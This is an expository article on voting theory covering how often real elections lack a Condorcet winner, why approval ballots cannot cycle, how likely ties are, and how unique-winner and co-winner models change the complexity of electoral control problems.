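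Their analysis of large electorates also shows that the 8.8% figure depends on an exact 50–50 split in every pair. Suppose that voters choose *abc* with probability 20% and each of the other five rankings with probability 16%. Then 52% of the population prefers *a* to *b*, and 52% prefers *a* to *c*, so the probability that *a* is the Condorcet winner approaches one as the electorate grows. If voters instead choose *abc*, *bca* and *cab* with probability 20% each and the other three rankings with equal shares of the remaining 40%, each link of the cycle (*a* over *b*, *b* over *c*, *c* over *a*) has 53.3% support, and the probability of a Condorcet winner approaches zero. Whether a large electorate is likely to have a Condorcet winner therefore depends on which way its preferences lean, which has to be estimated from data.

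### Surveys of national electorates

Most elections collect only first choices, so researchers must reconstruct voters' rankings from other sources. In 2014 Adrian Van Deemen reviewed 37 studies covering 265 elections. They reported 25 instances of the Condorcet paradox, a rate of 9.4%. That rate is probably too high, because elections with a cycle are more likely to be written up. Van Deemen concluded that the paradox's practical importance was still unsettled, largely for lack of reliable data.

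The broadest attempt to fill that gap is Barbaro and Kurella's *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox* (2025). It uses the Comparative Study of Electoral Systems, a set of post-election surveys in which respondents rate up to nine parties or candidates on an 11-point scale from dislike to like. The data cover about 424,000 respondents in 212 parliamentary and 41 presidential elections, held in 59 countries between 1996 and 2021. Barbaro and Kurella turned each respondent's ratings into a ranking, counting equal ratings as indifference and putting unrated parties last. They then computed the result of every pairwise contest, treating each country as a single district.

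None of the 212 parliamentary elections had a cycle that left it without a Condorcet winner, and only one presidential election did, in Peru in 2011. To see how much could be due to chance in sampling, Barbaro and Kurella redrew each sample 10,000 times with replacement. In 198 of the parliamentary elections, none of the redrawn samples contained such a cycle. In the Peruvian presidential election, 73.9% of them gave a consistent order. When they weighted the Peruvian respondents to correct for under-represented groups of voters, none of the 10,000 samples had the cycle, and Alejandro Toledo was the Condorcet winner in 96.7%. They conclude that there is "no robust evidence of cyclical majorities in any of the 253 elections".

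Cycles below the top were almost as rare. In about 8,000 groups of three parties or candidates, Barbaro and Kurella found five cycles.

Desai and Kalandrakis, cited by Barbaro and Kurella, studied 196 parliamentary elections and found a weak Condorcet winner among the parties in every one, but a strict one in only a small minority. Condorcet voting would therefore elect nobody in most of these elections, even though they too have no cycles.

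### Ranked ballots

Places that use ranked ballots provide more direct evidence. Todd and Volić (2026), in *BallotRank*, tested a new voting method on four collections of such ballots and reported how many had a Condorcet winner:

| Collection | Elections | No Condorcet winner |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 1998–2024 | 538 | 2 (0.4%) |
| Scottish council elections | 1,070 | 14 (1.3%) |
| Australian state and mayoral elections | 328 | 0 |
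| Condorcet Internet Voting Service, an online polling site | 22,309 | 5,884 (26.4%) |

The American set includes 28 elections for officers of the American Psychological Association. Across the first three rows, 16 of 1,936 elections (0.8%) had no Condorcet winner. These elections had five to seven candidates on average, and for that many candidates impartial culture predicts that 25% to 37% of elections will have no Condorcet winner.

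Fewer than 50 additional votes could have broken either American cycle. In the 2021 council election in Ward 2 of Minneapolis, Yusra Arab beat Cam Gordon by 225 votes, Gordon beat Robin Wonsley Worlobah by 73, and Worlobah beat Arab by 15. Sixteen more voters who preferred Arab to Worlobah would have made Arab the Condorcet winner. In a 2022 school board election in Oakland, California, Nick Resnick beat Pecolia Manigo by 557 votes, Mike Hutchinson beat Resnick by 299, and Manigo beat Hutchinson by 46.

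In *An Examination of Ranked Choice Voting in the United States, 2004-2022*, Graham-Squire and McCune (2023) found only one election without a Condorcet winner, the same Minneapolis contest, among 182 single-winner elections for public office. They deliberately left out every election in which a candidate won a majority of first choices. Such a candidate is automatically the Condorcet winner, so including those elections would have lowered the rate.

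The Institute for Mathematics and Democracy analysed about 4,000 ranked-ballot elections in 2024–25, including some 2,000 political elections in the United States, Australia and Scotland. McCormick (2025), in *Why Mathematicians Love Ranked Choice Voting*, reports that the study also included more than 60 million simulated elections. The study compared voting methods, and its summary does not include how often there was no Condorcet winner. It found that instant-runoff voting, which repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first choices, almost always elects the same person as methods that choose the Condorcet winner whenever there is one. This is at best indirect evidence that most elections have a Condorcet winner, since two methods can also agree when there is none.

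### Why large electorates rarely cycle

Voters' preferences are correlated. Someone who likes a left-wing party usually prefers its neighbours to a party on the far right. Barbaro and Kurella estimate that left–right distance accounts for about half of the variation in their respondents' ratings. A party between two others is therefore seldom anyone's last choice of the three. This pattern is a loose version of single-peaked preferences, which rule out cycles. Single-peakedness needn't hold exactly, and in most of the countries the ratings reflected two or three underlying dimensions.

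The Dutch election of 2017 shows how correlation prevents a cycle even when the margins are tiny. Among 938 respondents, the centrist party D66 beat the conservative VVD by 342 to 327, and the VVD beat the green party GroenLinks by 376 to 368. D66 also narrowly beat GroenLinks. Reversing the first two results, which had margins of 15 and 8, would create a cycle. The only strict ranking that helps reverse both is GroenLinks, then VVD, then D66, and just 50 respondents held it. Sixteen extra voters with this ranking would be enough, but a random draw would hardly ever supply them. Most other voters who help reverse one result help preserve the other or have no effect on it.

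Few candidates are serious contenders. The Minneapolis race had five candidates, but one lost to everybody and another beat just that one, so only three could be in the cycle. A formula that treats all five as equals overstates the chance of a cycle.

Some of the gap comes from how researchers gather and read the data. Barbaro and Kurella studied contests between national parties or between presidential candidates, so their method can't detect a cycle among individual candidates in a single district. Ranked ballots are also often incomplete. Minneapolis lets voters rank only three candidates, and when three candidates were left in the count there, 2,886 of the 8,915 remaining ballots named only one of them. A ballot that names only Gordon counts for neither Arab nor Worlobah, who were 15 votes apart, so full rankings could easily have removed the cycle. They could also have created cycles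 in other elections where the ballots show none.

When some ballots are incomplete, the definition of a Condorcet winner is ambiguous, because a candidate can have more supporters than a rival without having a majority of all voters. In Alaska's August 2022 special election for the US House, Nick Begich beat Mary Peltola by 93,052 to 79,558 in their pairwise contest, and Graham-Squire and McCune count him as the Condorcet winner. But 188,583 people voted, so fewer than half of them ranked Begich above Peltola. The two conditions are equivalent only when every ballot ranks both candidates. A study that required a majority of all voters would report more elections without a Condorcet winner.

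### Small groups with many options

The online polls in Todd and Volić's table are the elections in these data most like committee decisions, and more than a quarter of them have no Condorcet winner. Those that do have one averaged 33 ballots and nine options. Andrew Myers, who runs the polling site, studied an earlier and smaller set of its polls and found cycles in 17% of those with at least 10 votes, but in only 2.1% of those with at least 100.

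*Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022) covers many kinds of rankings, including sports results, and finds a Condorcet winner in 86% of its elections. Another 8% have only a weak Condorcet winner, so ties account for more than half of the elections without a Condorcet winner. Among its elections based on city rankings, only 37% have a Condorcet winner and another 28% have a weak one.

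Even when voters' preferences are correlated, a small group is less likely to have a Condorcet winner when there are many options. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (2015) cites simulations in which 15 voters prefer options that lie closer to them in a space of political positions. The probability of a Condorcet winner is 98% with three options and 59% with 50.

None of these sources shows how often a panel of five or six people would fail to find a Condorcet winner among 40 job applicants. The people on the polling site chose to take part, and its 26% figure combines cycles with ties and covers polls of very different sizes and purposes. Real panels also discuss the options and discard most of them before anyone writes down a ranking. Sauermann expects groups of friends to do much better than impartial culture predicts, because some holiday rentals are better than others. That is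 plausible, but it is an argument about what people probably prefer. The large political datasets can't be used to test it, because nearly all their elections have fewer than ten candidates and thousands of voters, and exact ties hardly ever happen with that many voters.

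## Why approval voting always has a winner but not always a unique one

Approval voting gives each candidate a numerical score, and any finite list of numbers has a largest one, so there is always at least one winner. Only a tie for the highest score can prevent a sole winner. If no voter approves of any candidate, for example, all the candidates tie at zero and all of them win.

If the number of voters is odd and there is no Condorcet winner, repeatedly stepping from a candidate to one who beats them eventually leads back to a candidate already visited. This can't happen with approval scores, because each step leads to a candidate with a higher score. With *m* candidates, the process therefore ends after at most *m* − 1 steps, at a candidate whom nobody outscores.

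A candidate with the highest score may share it with others, and this is the only case in which no candidate meets the strict-dominance requirement. An odd number of voters prevents pairwise ties when ballots are strict rankings, but it doesn't prevent approval ties, because an approval ballot can treat two candidates alike. For example, three voters who approve of {*a*}, {*b*} and {*a*, *b*} give *a* and *b* two votes each.

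### Approval ballots cannot form a cycle

An approval ballot also contains pairwise preferences, though only coarse ones. A voter who says yes to *c* and no to *d* prefers *c* to *d*, and a voter who gives both the same answer expresses no preference between them. For any two candidates *c* and *d*, let

- *p* be the number of voters who approve of both,
- *x* be the number who approve of *c* but not *d*,
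- *y* be the number who approve of *d* but not *c*.

Then s(*c*) = *p* + *x* and s(*d*) = *p* + *y*. The *p* voters who approve of both candidates add the same amount to each score, so s(*c*) − s(*d*) = *x* − *y*. Since *x* is N(*c*, *d*) and *y* is N(*d*, *c*), candidate *c* beats *d* in their pairwise contest exactly when *c* has the higher score.

Majority preferences on approval ballots therefore follow the order of the scores, which is transitive. If *a* beats *b* and *b* beats *c*, then *a* has a higher score than *c* and beats *c* too, so the three cannot form a majority cycle.

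Under approval voting, ties are transitive as well, because two candidates who tie have equal scores and so do equally well against everybody else. This need not hold when candidates are compared by majority vote on rankings. With the rankings *acb*, *acb*, *bac* and *cba*, candidate *a* ties with *b* and beats *c*, but *b* loses to *c*.

A sole approval winner is exactly the Condorcet winner of the ballots, and tied approval winners are exactly the weak Condorcet winners. Condorcet voting on the same ballots would elect the sole approval winner when there is one and nobody when there is a tie. A candidate's approval score doesn't depend on who else is running, so a sole winner stays the sole winner when other candidates drop out. This property is called Unique-WARP.

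"Majority" here means a majority of the voters who distinguish between the two candidates, and there may be very few of them. If three voters approve of {*a*, *b*}, one of {*a*} and one of {*c*}, the scores are four for *a*, three for *b* and one for *c*. Candidate *a* beats *b* by one vote to none, because the other four voters do not distinguish between *a* and *b*.

### From ballots to preferences

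Brams and Fishburn proved this link in *Approval Voting* (1978) for voters with dichotomous preferences. Such voters divide the candidates into a better group and a worse group and are indifferent within each.

Such a voter has only one reasonable ballot: to approve the whole better group and nobody else. Any other ballot never gives the voter a better result and sometimes gives a worse one. If everyone votes this way, the ballots contain all the voters' preferences, and the candidates with the highest score are exactly those who beat or tie every other candidate. Ken-ichi Inada had already shown in 1964 that there is always at least one such candidate when voters have dichotomous preferences.

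Brams and Fishburn also proved that no other method in which voters mark names without ranking them has this property. Suppose one voter likes only *a*, five like only *b*, and five like *a* and *c* equally. More voters prefer *a* to *b* than the reverse (6 to 5), and more prefer *a* to *c* (1 to 0). Approval voting elects *a* with six votes, against five each for *b* and *c*. If each voter may mark only one name, and two of the last five choose *c*, then *b* wins with five votes to four for *a* and two for *c*.

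The proof that approval ballots cannot produce a majority cycle relies only on arithmetic, so it holds whatever the voters' preferences are. The theorem that the approval winner is a Condorcet winner of the voters' actual preferences assumes that those preferences are dichotomous. Brams and Fishburn acknowledge that the comparison with other methods becomes much less clear once voters sort candidates into three or more levels.

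### The three-voter cycle on approval ballots

Suppose the three voters in the majority cycle, who rank *abc*, *bca* and *cab*, use approval ballots. Each voter approves of their first choice, rejects their last and may or may not approve of their second. This gives eight possible elections.

| Who also approves of a second choice | Score of *a* | Score of *b* | Score of *c* | Winner set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
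| Nobody | 1 | 1 | 1 | {*a*, *b*, *c*} |
| Voter 1 (*abc*) | 1 | 2 | 1 | {*b*} |
| Voter 2 (*bca*) | 1 | 1 | 2 | {*c*} |
| Voter 3 (*cab*) | 2 | 1 | 1 | {*a*} |
| Voters 1 and 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | {*b*, *c*} |
| Voters 1 and 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | {*a*, *b*} |
| Voters 2 and 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | {*a*, *c*} |
| All three | 2 | 2 | 2 | {*a*, *b*, *c*} |

Every non-empty set of candidates wins in some row of the table, although the voters' rankings never change. In the second row, *b* wins alone even though voters 1 and 3 both rank *a* above *b*. Voter 1 approves of both and voter 3 approves of neither, so their ballots don't record that preference. Only voter 2 approves of one and not the other, so *b* beats *a* 1–0 on the ballots, although *a* beats *b* 2–1 on the rankings. Each of the other two sole winners also loses to another candidate on the rankings.

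The cycle can reappear when voters respond to a result. Brams and Sanver (2005), in *Critical Strategies Under Approval Voting*, use these three rankings to show that an approval election may have no stable sole winner. They assume that voters are sincere, meaning that anyone who approves of a candidate also approves of everyone they rank higher. Suppose that voter 3 approves of {*c*, *a*} and the others approve only of their first choices, so that *a* wins alone. Voter 2, who ranks *a* last, can also approve of *c*, which creates a tie between *a* and *c*. Voter 3 can then stop approving of *a*, which makes *c* the sole winner.

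Now voter 1, who ranks *c* last, can add *b* to create a tie, and voter 2 can drop *c* so that *b* wins. Voter 3 can then add *a*, and when voter 1 drops *b*, all three ballots are back where they started. The winner has changed from *a* to *c* to *b* and back to *a*, and each time a majority prefers the new winner to the previous one. Each of the six ballot changes gives the voter who makes it a better result, and every ballot is sincere.

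### Merit or indeterminacy

In *The problem of indeterminacy in approval, multiple, and truncated voting systems*, Saari and Van Newenhizen (1988) regard this dependence on where voters draw the line as a serious defect. In their example with 15 voters, six rank *acb*, five *bca* and four *cba*. Candidate *c* is the Condorcet winner, beating *a* by 9 to 6 and *b* by 10 to 5.

Suppose every voter approves of their first choice. Let *t* be the number of the first 11 voters who also approve of *c*, and *z* the number of the last four who also approve of *b*. The scores are then 6 for *a*, 5 + *z* for *b* and 4 + *t* for *c*. If nobody approves of a second choice, *a* wins. With *z* = 2 and *t* = 0, *b* wins, and with *z* = 0 and *t* = 3, *c* wins. With *z* = 1 and *t* = 2, all three tie with 6.

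Saari and Van Newenhizen write that any election outcome is possible in this example, which is slightly too strong if it means every ranking. Candidate *c* needs at least six votes to overtake *b*, and six is enough to tie with *a*, so the order *a*, *c*, *b* can't occur. Every non-empty set of winners can occur, though, and their general theorem doesn't depend on the example. It applies to every method that allows more than one way to count the same ranking. With three or more candidates, each such method has electorates whose sincere ballots can produce any tie-free order of the candidates.

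Saari and Van Newenhizen prove that for any choice of majority preferences between pairs of candidates, including those that give a Condorcet winner, there are electorates with those preferences for which approval voting can produce any order. This remains true after small changes in how many voters hold each ranking. They contrast approval voting with the Borda count, which gives points for each place in a ranking and so produces only one result for each set of rankings. In the 15-voter example, the Borda count puts *c* first.

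Brams, Fishburn and Merrill replied in *The responsiveness of approval voting* (1988) that this indeterminacy is a virtue. A voter's choice of which candidates to approve can reflect how strongly the voter feels about each one, which a ranking leaves out. They also argued that approval voting reduces the incentive to misrepresent preferences, and used data from a then-recent election to argue that the Borda count is highly vulnerable to strategic voting.

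Saari and Van Newenhizen replied in *Is approval voting an ‘unmitigated evil’?* (1988) that their critics had praised the benefits without weighing the costs. They argued that most possible electorates are indeterminate, so a small group could decide the result and minor changes in how voters fill in their ballots could reverse it.

The theorems concern which results are possible, and possible results can be very unlikely. If each of the 15 voters in the example tossed a fair coin to decide whether to approve of a second choice, *c* would win alone 85% of the time and *b* 6% of the time. About 9% of elections would end in a tie, and *a* would win alone about once in 2,700 elections. Real voters don't decide at random, though. If nearly all of them approved of only one candidate, perhaps because their parties told them to, *a* would win.

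Brams and Sanver defend the range of outcomes by working out which candidates can win. A candidate *d* cannot be among the winners if, for some rival *c*, the voters who rank *c* first and *d* last outnumber those who prefer *d* to *c*. Otherwise some set of sincere ballots elects *d*, possibly in a tie. Sincere ballots can always elect a Condorcet winner, but they can also elect a candidate who loses every pairwise contest. For example, if three voters rank *abc*, two rank *bca* and two rank *cba*, then *a* loses to both *b* and *c* by four votes to three. But if everyone approves only of a first choice, *a* wins with three votes to two each for the others.

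If there is a Condorcet winner, some set of sincere ballots elects that candidate and leaves no group of voters with a reason to change their ballots together. Brams and Sanver prove that only a Condorcet winner can be a sole winner that is stable in this sense.

Letting voters choose how many candidates to approve can also help the Condorcet winner. Suppose that six voters rank *abc*, four rank *bac*, four rank *bca* and three rank *cab*. Candidate *a* is the Condorcet winner, beating *b* by 9 to 8 and *c* by 10 to 7. If every voter must approve one candidate, *b* wins with eight votes to six for *a*. If every voter must approve two, *b* wins again, by 14 to 13. But if the four *bac* voters and the three *cab* voters approve two candidates and the rest approve one, *a* wins with 13 votes to eight for *b*. Fishburn and Brams show in *Approval voting, Condorcet's principle, and runoff elections*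 that approval voting is the only method without rankings that can always elect the Condorcet winner through sincere and reasonable ballots. This doesn't ensure that voters will approve the right number of candidates to elect that winner.

The dispute is over whether the position of the line carries information. In the three-voter cycle, voter 1 may approve of *b* because *b* is almost as good as *a*, and then electing *b* makes sense. But voter 1 may dislike *b* and approve of it only for fear that *c* will win, in which case the same ballot reflects a guess about the other voters. Brams and Fishburn's own theory doesn't determine which ballot voter 1 should cast, since it accepts both {*a*} and {*a*, *b*} as reasonable for a voter who ranks *abc*. Voters with dichotomous preferences don't face this choice, so the objection doesn't apply to them. It also matters less for election control,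 where the chair takes the ballots as given.

### How often the top score is tied

In the simplest benchmark, each of the *n* voters approves of each candidate independently with probability 1/2. All approval ballots are then equally likely, as all rankings are under impartial culture. Two given candidates have equal scores with probability (2*n* choose *n*)/4^*n*, which is close to 1/√(π*n*).

With three candidates, any of three pairs might tie, and in a large electorate the third candidate has more approvals than a tied pair about half the time. The probability of a tie for first place is therefore about 0.85 divided by the square root of *n*. The table lists this probability for several sizes of electorate, next to the earlier figures for Condorcet voting under impartial culture.

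| Voters | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 100 | 101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval voting: tie for first place | 48.4% | 41.4% | 36.8% | 33.5% | 30.9% | 8.3% | 8.2% |
| Condorcet voting: no winner | 66.7% | 5.6% | 55.6% | 6.9% | 49.1% | about 20% | 8.7% |

The chance of an approval tie falls steadily as the electorate grows, without the zigzag between odd and even electorates. A committee of three or five that votes at random is much more likely to lack a sole winner under approval voting than under Condorcet voting. The comparison reverses in large electorates. With 10,000 voters the chance of an approval tie is about 0.85% and still shrinking, while the Condorcet figure levels off at 8.8%.

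Xia (2020), in *How Likely Are Large Elections Tied?*, finds the same square-root rate for most common ranking rules when all rankings are equally likely. Xia also reports Marchant's 2001 result that, under approval voting with *n* voters, the probability that all *m* candidates tie shrinks in proportion to *n* to the power (1 − *m*)/2. For three candidates, it falls like 1/*n*. With 10,000 random voters, a three-way tie happens about once in 27,000 elections. Xia cites an Alabama law that has the sheriff draw lots when the two leading candidates for a county office tie but makes no provision for a three-way tie.

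A small difference in popularity makes ties much rarer only if the electorate is large. Suppose each voter approves of *c* with probability 52% and of *d* with probability 48%. With 100 voters, the two tie in 4.8% of elections, compared with 5.6% if they are equally popular. With 10,000 voters, the probability of a tie is less than one in a billion.

These calculations assume that voters judge each candidate separately. If supporters of one candidate usually approve of another as well, ties become more likely, because only voters who approve of exactly one of the two can separate them. In the US presidential election of 1800, each elector cast two equal votes, which is like an approval ballot with exactly two names. All 73 electors who voted for Thomas Jefferson also voted for his running mate, Aaron Burr, and nobody else voted for either, so the two tied. The House of Representatives needed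 36 rounds of voting to choose Jefferson, and the Twelfth Amendment then changed the procedure.

Evidence from other real ballots is mostly indirect. In *Ties in Multiwinner Approval Voting*, Janeczko and Faliszewski (2023) generated elections from random models and real-life data and found that ties are quite frequent in elections of moderate size. They studied committees, where a tie for the last seat is enough to make the result ambiguous, so their findings don't give a tie rate for single-office elections. Under ordinary approval voting, counting approvals is enough to tell whether the winning committee is unique, but they prove that this check is computationally hard for several rules designed to represent voters proportionally.

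Xia also measured how often ties occur in PrefLib, a public collection of real rankings. The Borda count produced a tie in 1.6% of the elections there, and the veto rule in 31.3%. Under the veto rule, each voter votes against their last choice, which amounts to approving everyone else. Xia attributes the high rate to elections with more candidates than voters. If a panel of five chooses among 40 job applicants this way, the members can reject at most five, so at least 35 tie for first place.

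## How the unique-winner condition changes a control problem

A tie for first place is enough for a chair who accepts a shared victory but not for one who needs a sole winner, so researchers state each control problem in two versions. Each version is a yes-or-no question about an *instance*, which consists of an election, a target candidate *p* and the actions open to the chair. The answer is yes if at least one of these actions achieves the chair's goal. In control by adding voters, for example, an instance contains the candidates, the current votes, the target, a pool of unregistered voters and a limit *k* on how many of them the chair may register. A chair who adds or deletes candidates or voters may also do nothing, so the answer is yes whenever the goal already holds.

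### Two versions of each goal

Let W be the winner set after the chair has acted. The table lists when the chair succeeds.

| Goal | Unique-winner model | Co-winner model |
|---|---|---|
| Constructive | *p* is the only member of W | *p* belongs to W, alone or with others |
| Destructive | W is anything other than {*p*} | *p* does not belong to W |

A sole winner is also one of the winners, so a yes in the unique-winner version of a constructive control problem implies a yes in the co-winner version. For destructive problems the implication runs the other way, since a candidate who isn't among the winners can't be the sole winner. The chair's goal is therefore easier to reach in the co-winner model when control is constructive, and harder when it is destructive.

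Carleton, Chavrimootoo and colleagues (2024) call these relations obvious in *Separating and Collapsing Electoral Control Types*, but the two destructive versions are easy to mix up. Faliszewski, Hemaspaandra and Hemaspaandra (2010) swap them in the running text of *Multimode Control Attacks on Elections*, although their formal definition is correct.

### One tie, opposite answers

Suppose one voter approves only of *a*, another approves only of *b*, and the chair has no unregistered voters to add. Under approval voting the winner set is {*a*, *b*}, and the chair can't change it.

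| Question | Unique-winner model | Co-winner model |
|---|---|---|
| Can the chair make *a* win? | No | Yes |
| Can the chair stop *a* from winning? | Yes | No |

The unique-winner model has the same effect as breaking every tie against the target, and the co-winner model has the same effect as breaking every tie in the target's favour. This holds for both goals, so the answers in the second row are the reverse of those in the first.

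The models can also disagree when the chair has real choices. For example, the four approval ballots {*a*, *b*}, {*a*}, {*b*, *c*} and {*a*, *c*} give *a* three votes and *b* and *c* two each, and the pool contains two voters who approve only of *b*. If the chair may add one voter, *b* can at best tie with *a* at three votes. The chair can then make *b* win only in the co-winner model, and can stop *a* from winning only in the unique-winner model. If the chair may add both voters, *b* can win alone with four votes, which achieves both goals in both models.

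### When nobody wins

An empty winner set affects the two goals differently, but its effect is the same in both models. If one voter ranks *ab* and another ranks *ba*, Condorcet voting elects nobody. Candidate *a* is then neither the sole winner nor one of several winners, so in both models a constructive chair who favours *a* has failed and a destructive chair who opposes *a* has succeeded. The next table covers every type of outcome for a target *p* and a rival *q*.

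| Winner set | Constructive, unique-winner | Constructive, co-winner | Destructive, unique-winner | Destructive, co-winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {*p*} | Success | Success | Failure | Failure |
| {*p*, *q*} | Failure | Success | Success | Failure |
| {*q*} | Failure | Failure | Success | Success |
| Empty | Failure | Failure | Success | Success |

The unique-winner and nonunique-winner models give different results only when *p* ties with another candidate. A destructive chair is equally satisfied if *q* wins or if nobody wins, so a rule that can elect nobody gives that chair an extra way to succeed.

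The extra way can also require adding fewer voters. Suppose the pool for the seven-voter election from the first section contains only voters who rank *a* > *c* > *b*. Adding one of them is enough to unseat the Condorcet winner *c*, as before, but electing *a* takes two. With two added, *a* beats *c* by 5 to 4 and *b* by 6 to 3.

### Stopping one candidate by promoting another

*Anyone but Him*, by Hemaspaandra and colleagues, shows that Condorcet and approval voting are both vulnerable to constructive control by deleting candidates but immune to destructive control by the same means. These results seem contradictory, because a chair who can make one candidate win should also be able to stop another from winning. The paper explains in a footnote why the results are consistent, using a link between the two goals.

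The link holds for strongly voiced rules, which elect at least one candidate whenever there is a candidate. Suppose the chair wants to prevent *p* from being the sole winner.

1. Somebody always wins. So if *p* isn't the sole winner, at least one rival is in the winner set, either instead of *p* or in a tie with *p*.
2. Conversely, if any rival is in the winner set, *p* isn't the sole winner.
3. The chair can therefore go through the rivals one at a time and ask of each rival *d* whether the same kind of control can make *d* a winner, possibly in a tie.
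4. If the answer is yes for any rival, destructive control succeeds. If it is no for all of them, destructive control fails.

With *m* candidates, this takes at most *m* − 1 constructive questions. A fast algorithm for co-winner constructive control therefore gives a fast algorithm for unique-winner destructive control. Unless P = NP, a strongly voiced rule cannot be resistant to a kind of destructive control if the co-winner version of its constructive counterpart is easy.

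The link connects constructive control in the co-winner model with destructive control in the unique-winner model, and a tie counts as a success for the chair in both. Faliszewski, Hemaspaandra and colleagues (2008), in *Llull and Copeland Voting Computationally Resist Bribery and Control*, point out that researchers can use it to turn results about the first problem into results about the second. There is no equally simple link for a destructive chair in the co-winner model, who must keep *p* out of the winner set altogether, because two rivals may tie ahead of *p* even if neither can win alone.

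The results for deleting candidates are consistent with the link, which requires the destructive problem to be no harder than the constructive one. Immunity to destructive control makes the destructive problem trivial, since the answer is yes if *p* isn't the sole winner at the start and no if *p* is.

The footnote omits a condition needed for control by deleting candidates. A destructive chair may not delete *p*, so the constructive questions about the rivals must also forbid it. With the four approval ballots above, a chair who deletes *a* leaves *b* and *c* tied for first place, so *b* can become a winner. But a chair who may delete only *b* or *c* can't stop *a* from winning alone. Without the condition, the procedure would return yes when the correct answer is no.

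Condorcet voting isn't strongly voiced, so step 1 fails. In the seven-voter election, suppose the chair may add just one voter, who ranks *a* > *c* > *b*. Adding this voter can't make *a* or *b* a winner, so the answer to every constructive question is no. Yet the chair can unseat *c* by adding the voter, which leaves the election without a winner. Hemaspaandra and her co-authors therefore also ask whether the chair can bring about an empty winner set.

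Condorcet voting also allows a more direct test. Candidate *c* stops being the Condorcet winner as soon as one rival *d* ties or beats *c* head-to-head, so that N(*d*, *c*) ≥ N(*c*, *d*). The chair can check for each rival in turn whether this is achievable, without working out who would win afterwards.

Even a strongly voiced rule can produce no winner if the chair splits the election into rounds, because the final may have no candidates. Suppose there are two voters, one who approves of {*a*, *b*} and one who approves of {*a*, *c*}, so *a* wins with two votes. If the chair puts each voter in a separate first-round group, *a* ties with *b* in one group and with *c* in the other. Under the ties-eliminate rule nobody advances, so *a* loses. No way of dividing the two voters makes *b* or *c* a winner, so the chair again has to consider an empty winner set separately.

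### When the two versions coincide

Two control problems *coincide* under a voting rule if they have the same answer for every instance. Chavrimootoo and colleagues worked out exactly when this happens for the unique-winner and co-winner versions of the same problem. Their theorem, published in June 2026 and revised that August, covers five kinds of control: adding candidates with a limit, adding candidates without a limit, deleting candidates, adding voters and deleting voters. For each of these and for any voting rule, the following three statements are equivalent:

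- The rule is weakly resolute, meaning that it never elects more than one candidate.
- The unique-winner and co-winner versions of the constructive problem coincide.
- The unique-winner and co-winner versions of the destructive problem coincide.

A short proof goes as follows.

1. Suppose the rule is weakly resolute. Any action that makes *p* a winner makes *p* the sole winner, because there is no room for a second one. The constructive versions therefore coincide.
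2. Under the same rule, any action that stops *p* from being the sole winner removes *p* from the winner set, because *p* can't share a victory. The destructive versions therefore coincide too.
3. Now suppose the rule isn't weakly resolute. Then some election has at least two winners. Let *p* be one of them, and give the chair a limit of zero or an empty pool, so that the winner set can't change.
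4. For this instance, the constructive problem has the answer yes in the co-winner version and no in the unique-winner version. The destructive problem has the answer no in the co-winner version and yes in the unique-winner version. Neither pair coincides.

The published proof uses a longer argument to get from the constructive versions to the destructive ones. It supposes that the constructive versions coincide and that some action leaves *p* tied with a candidate *d*. Since the chair can make *d* a co-winner, the chair can also make *d* the sole winner, which keeps *p* from winning. This argument has a gap for deleting candidates, because the action that makes *d* the sole winner might delete *p*, which a destructive chair may not do. The theorem is still correct, since steps 3 and 4 show directly that a rule whose constructive versions coincide must be weakly resolute.

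The theorem covers ten pairs of problems, one for each combination of the five kinds of control with the two goals. Weak resoluteness is a property of the voting rule alone, so under any given rule the two problems coincide in all ten pairs or in none. A single tied election under the rule is enough to make them differ in all ten.

Condorcet voting never elects more than one candidate, so the unique-winner and co-winner versions coincide in all ten pairs of control problems. The rule already requires strict dominance, so a chair who asks for a sole winner adds no further condition. Approval voting can elect several candidates, as the ballots {*a*} and {*b*} show, so the two versions differ in all ten pairs. Under approval voting, strict dominance is part of the chair's goal only in the unique-winner model.

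Chavrimootoo and colleagues also examined seven families of voting rules, of which only ranked pairs is weakly resolute. Ranked pairs confirms pairwise victories from the largest majority to the smallest, skips any that contradict earlier ones, and breaks ties by a fixed order. Of the 322 pairs of control problems they compared, 62 coincide under ranked pairs and at most 16 under any of the other rules. These totals include control by partition, to which the theorem doesn't extend. The unique-winner and co-winner versions of some partition problems also coincide under approval voting.

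### Different answers, similar difficulty

Two versions of a control problem that agree on every instance are the same problem, so they are equally hard, but versions that differ on some instances may be equally hard too. Faliszewski and his co-authors proved their control results for the Copeland rule in both the unique-winner and co-winner models. David Parkes and Lirong Xia studied the Schulze rule in the unique-winner model and remarked that their results also hold in the co-winner model.

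Researchers have found larger contrasts for manipulation. *The Complexity of Online Manipulation of Sequential Elections* (Hemaspaandra, Hemaspaandra and Rothe, 2013) studies elections in which people vote one after another and the manipulators know only the votes already cast. Votes are weighted, and the candidate with the greatest total weight of first choices wins. In the co-winner model, a fast algorithm determines whether the manipulators can succeed. In the unique-winner model, the problem is NP-hard if they want to stop a candidate and coNP-hard if they want to elect one. The class coNP is the counterpart of NP for problems whose "no" answers are quick to check.

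The 2012 version of the paper mentions one other such contrast, for weighted manipulation of certain Copeland rules. The contrast appears only with three candidates. The problem is easy in both models with fewer candidates and NP-complete in both with more.

The two versions can also require different reasoning when both are easy. In *Coalitional Manipulation for Schulze's Rule*, Gaspers, Kalinowski and colleagues (2013) found fast algorithms for a group of manipulators in both models, but they argue that the conditions for the group's success differ substantially.

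### A constructive and a destructive problem never coincide

Chavrimootoo and colleagues proved that no voting rule can make a constructive control problem coincide with a destructive one, whichever winner models the two problems use. They compared only problems with the same kind of input. For example, an instance of control by adding voters includes a pool of voters who can be added, and an instance of control by deleting voters doesn't, so the two can't be meaningfully compared. Of the 946 possible pairs of the 44 standard problems, 322 are comparable.

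The proof uses an election with a single candidate *p* and a single vote. The winner set is either {*p*} or empty, so no tie is possible and the two winner models agree. If the chair has nobody to add and a limit of zero, the outcome is fixed. If *p* wins, the answer is yes for the constructive problem and no for the destructive problem. If nobody wins, the answers are reversed. A similar argument covers partition, because splitting such a small election can't change whether *p* wins.

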